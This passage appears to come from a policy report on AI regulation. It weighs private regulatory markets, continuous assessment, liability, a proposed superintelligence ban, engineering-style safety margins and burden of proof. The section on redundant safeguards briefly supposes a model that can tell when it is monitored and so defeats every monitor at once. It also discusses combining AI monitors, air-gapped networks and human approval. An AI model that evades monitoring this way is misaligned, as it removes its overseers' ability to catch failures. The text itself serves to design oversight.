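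*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments set the outcomes and leave the methods to licensed private regulators. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for customers. The government would regulate the regulators and check that they achieved the outcomes.

The attraction is that competition could bring money and talent into inventing better ways to regulate. Governments have trouble matching the industry's resources. Clark and Hadfield note that in 2017 America's National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development.

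The proposal works best where governments can measure results. When disasters are rare, governments could take decades to find out which private regulators are effective. Suppose the companies under a strict regulator have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and those under a lax one have a 1 in 100 chance. There is still about a 90% chance that the companies under the lax regulator will cause no disasters in ten years. In the meantime, the lax regulator may attract more customers because its oversight costs them less.

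Clark and Hadfield recognise that private regulators may serve their customers instead of the public. They examine credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings, and find more hopeful examples in medical devices and British legal services. ARI, which would eventually let private verifiers do some of the checking, proposes that developers pay the verifiers' fees into a fund run by the regulator. The regulator would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer. Verifiers would rotate, and the government would eventually choose one of the two verifiers examining each kind of risk. These measures would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but they would not help verifiers measure risks that nobody knows how to measure.

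### Judging models by what they do

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of several technology companies, objects to relying on pre-release tests. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argues that nobody can foresee every task, tool and setting in which people will use a model, and that some of those tools will not exist when the tests take place. He would keep testing as a baseline but put most of the effort into continuous, independent assessment of systems in use. Duties would target demonstrable harm and grow with a system's impact and autonomy. Companies that monitored honestly and fixed problems quickly would get some legal protection.

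He is right about the limits of advance testing, and his argument is a good reason to require monitoring. But the July attack happened during testing, so a regime that focused on released products would have started too late. Continuous assessment also cannot undo a harm such as an epidemic, or reach copies of an openly released model on other people's computers.

The comparison with people supports Stoica less than it first appears to. The law restricts some people before they do harm, for example by requiring a licence to fly an airliner or handle explosives, and Stoica himself mentions qualifications for drivers and doctors. Most people can also do only limited damage before someone stops them, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

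### Liability when the harm is too large

Liability seems well suited to poorly understood risks because the government can make developers pay for harm without having to predict how a model will fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's failure to do so caused such harm.

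The incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion in harm:

- The expected harm to society is $2 billion a year.
- The company can lose no more than its $50 billion, so its expected cost is $50 million a year.
- If victims have only an even chance of tracing the harm to the company, its expected cost falls to $25 million.

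A precaution that removed the risk for $200 million a year would be well worth the money to society, but a company that considered only its legal costs would not pay for it. The government could require developers to carry insurance, which would make more money available to victims and give insurers a reason to inspect developers. But insurers would be missing the same data as everyone else, and they can go bankrupt too.

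Tracing the harm would be especially hard after a biological attack. The attacker might have used textbooks, websites and several models, some of them running on a private computer. A court would have to decide whether one model's help made the difference, which researchers had trouble determining even in a controlled trial.

Some proposals would deliberately weaken liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that developers could volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies. A developer that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, which would give companies a strong reason to join. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that several bodies trying different approaches would learn faster.

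If a certifying body overlooked a danger of misuse, immunity for certified developers would deprive victims of their claim just when oversight had failed. ARI would give developers no immunity for passing an examination. It would consider limited protection for private verifiers, but only while government examiners were checking the same risks. Keeping liability alongside other rules seems wiser, since it still deters the many harms that a company can afford to pay for.

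### Prohibition

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban both permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and developers would then need the agency's approval to deploy an advanced system (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

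The case for a ban is that it does not require anyone to predict exactly how the banned systems would fail. If a failure could be irreversible, as human extinction would be, and nobody knows how to prevent it, an unnecessary ban is the safer mistake because Congress can repeal it. Cappelletti reports that several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill.

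But a ban still depends on recognising what it forbids. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six characteristics it lists is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that existing models can automate such research, so by their account the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Supporters could reply that they want to stop the most advanced work anyway, but criminalising possession of an existing system goes much further than pausing the development of new ones.

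A ban can also fail because it is too vague or takes effect too late. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals to prohibit whatever could lead to human extinction, because the law has to act before the harm occurs. It recommends clear thresholds for dangerous precursors, as in nuclear treaties. However, inspectors cannot measure how close a model is to superintelligence as dependably as they can weigh enriched uranium, so a precise threshold for AI would have to use an imperfect proxy, such as training compute.

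Opponents such as ITIF (2026), a think tank that favours technological innovation, also say a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and higher productivity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes a position between the two sides. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and supports a federal AI agency, but he opposes a permanent, US-only ban.

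The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) describes one and argues that it would have been technically sufficient at the time. The paper concedes that governments lacked the political will to adopt the agreement, and that progress in AI could make it less effective. A pause would be most useful if governments used it to gain the missing knowledge, for example by funding larger trials and training examiners. Otherwise, they would face the same choice when it ended.

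### What engineers do when they are unsure

Engineers have ways to protect people from failures they cannot fully predict. Four of these methods have possible equivalents in AI, though some would work better than others.

**Safety margins.** An engineer makes a structure stronger than the calculations require, in case they are wrong. An AI regulator could set a capability limit well below the dangerous level. Suppose a score of 60 on some test would be dangerous. If skilled outsiders can usually get 10 more points out of a model than its developer can, and scores are rising by 5 points a month with two months until the next test, the limit should be 40:

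60 − 10 − (2 × 5) = 40

This can work where a test tracks the danger closely. But for most risks, nobody knows which score would be dangerous, and progress can use up a safety margin quickly. For example, the best scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose by an average of almost nine points a month between March and November 2026.

Engineers add redundant safeguards so that one failure does not cause a disaster. Suppose a model has three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is 0.1%. If there is also a 1% chance of something that defeats all of them at once, such as the model being able to tell when it is monitored, the chance of total failure rises to about 1.1%. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would reduce it only to about 1.01%.

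Redundant AI safeguards are therefore useful mainly when they work in different ways. Three AI monitors built from the same model may miss the same failures. A better combination might be one monitor, a network with no physical connection to the internet, and a person who must approve certain actions. A regulator could require this variety without knowing which safeguard will fail.

**Limits on untested designs.** The steel industry's list of approved joints restricts each joint to the sizes that tests support. AI developers could similarly limit a new model's users, tools and time working alone, and relax the limits as they gain experience. This is probably the most practical of the four, because it reduces the possible damage from failures that nobody has imagined. The limits should start inside the company, since ARI notes that internal models can reach dangerous thresholds before the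 public can use them. Developers cannot enforce these limits on a model whose weights are openly available, so releasing weights requires stronger evidence beforehand.

Independent experts check an unusual tower before an official approves it. Frontier AI now has outside reviewers too, but no American state requires anyone to act on their findings. Governments could fix this fairly easily by letting an official withhold approval until the developer has answered the reviewers' objections. The history of the welded steel joint suggests that review helps least when the whole field shares a mistaken belief.

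### Who should have to prove what?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Imagine 100 new models, two of which are dangerous. The available tests show that 40 are safe and one is dangerous. The results are inconclusive for the other 59, which include the second dangerous model.

| Who has to prove the case? | What happens to the 59 uncertain models? |
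|---|---|
| The developer must show that the model is safe | All 59 stay off the market, including 58 safe ones |
| The regulator must show that the model is dangerous | Developers can release all 59, including the dangerous one |

Which mistake is worse depends on the harm. Holding back 58 useful models would be reasonable to prevent a pandemic but excessive to prevent a minor fraud.

The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns. A developer that must prove its case has a reason to pay for better tests, which would shrink the uncertain group. If the regulator must prove its case instead, a developer may gain by not looking closely. The developer also controls the model, the records and the staff who understand them, so it can usually produce the evidence more cheaply than the regulator can.

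Existing proposals assign the burden of proof differently. Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new frontier system. ARI's plan puts the burden on the developer when it disagrees with the government about a safeguard, but on the government when it wants to extend an emergency order. The federal government currently holds back some models based on what ARI calls "unspecified criteria", so a developer may not know what it has to prove.

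A sensible rule would place a heavier burden of proof on developers for steps that are harder to reverse. A developer could begin a small, closely monitored trial on its own servers unless the regulator objected. It would have to show that the trial had gone well and that its safeguards had withstood a serious attack before it could release the model widely. It would need the strongest evidence to publish the weights, because it could never take them back.

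No developer can prove that a model is safe in every situation, so a law that demanded this would amount to a ban. Developers should instead have to show specific things, such as which tests they ran, how the safeguards performed against skilled attackers, and why they rejected further precautions. The regulator should have to respond by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal, so that the developer knows what evidence would change the decision.
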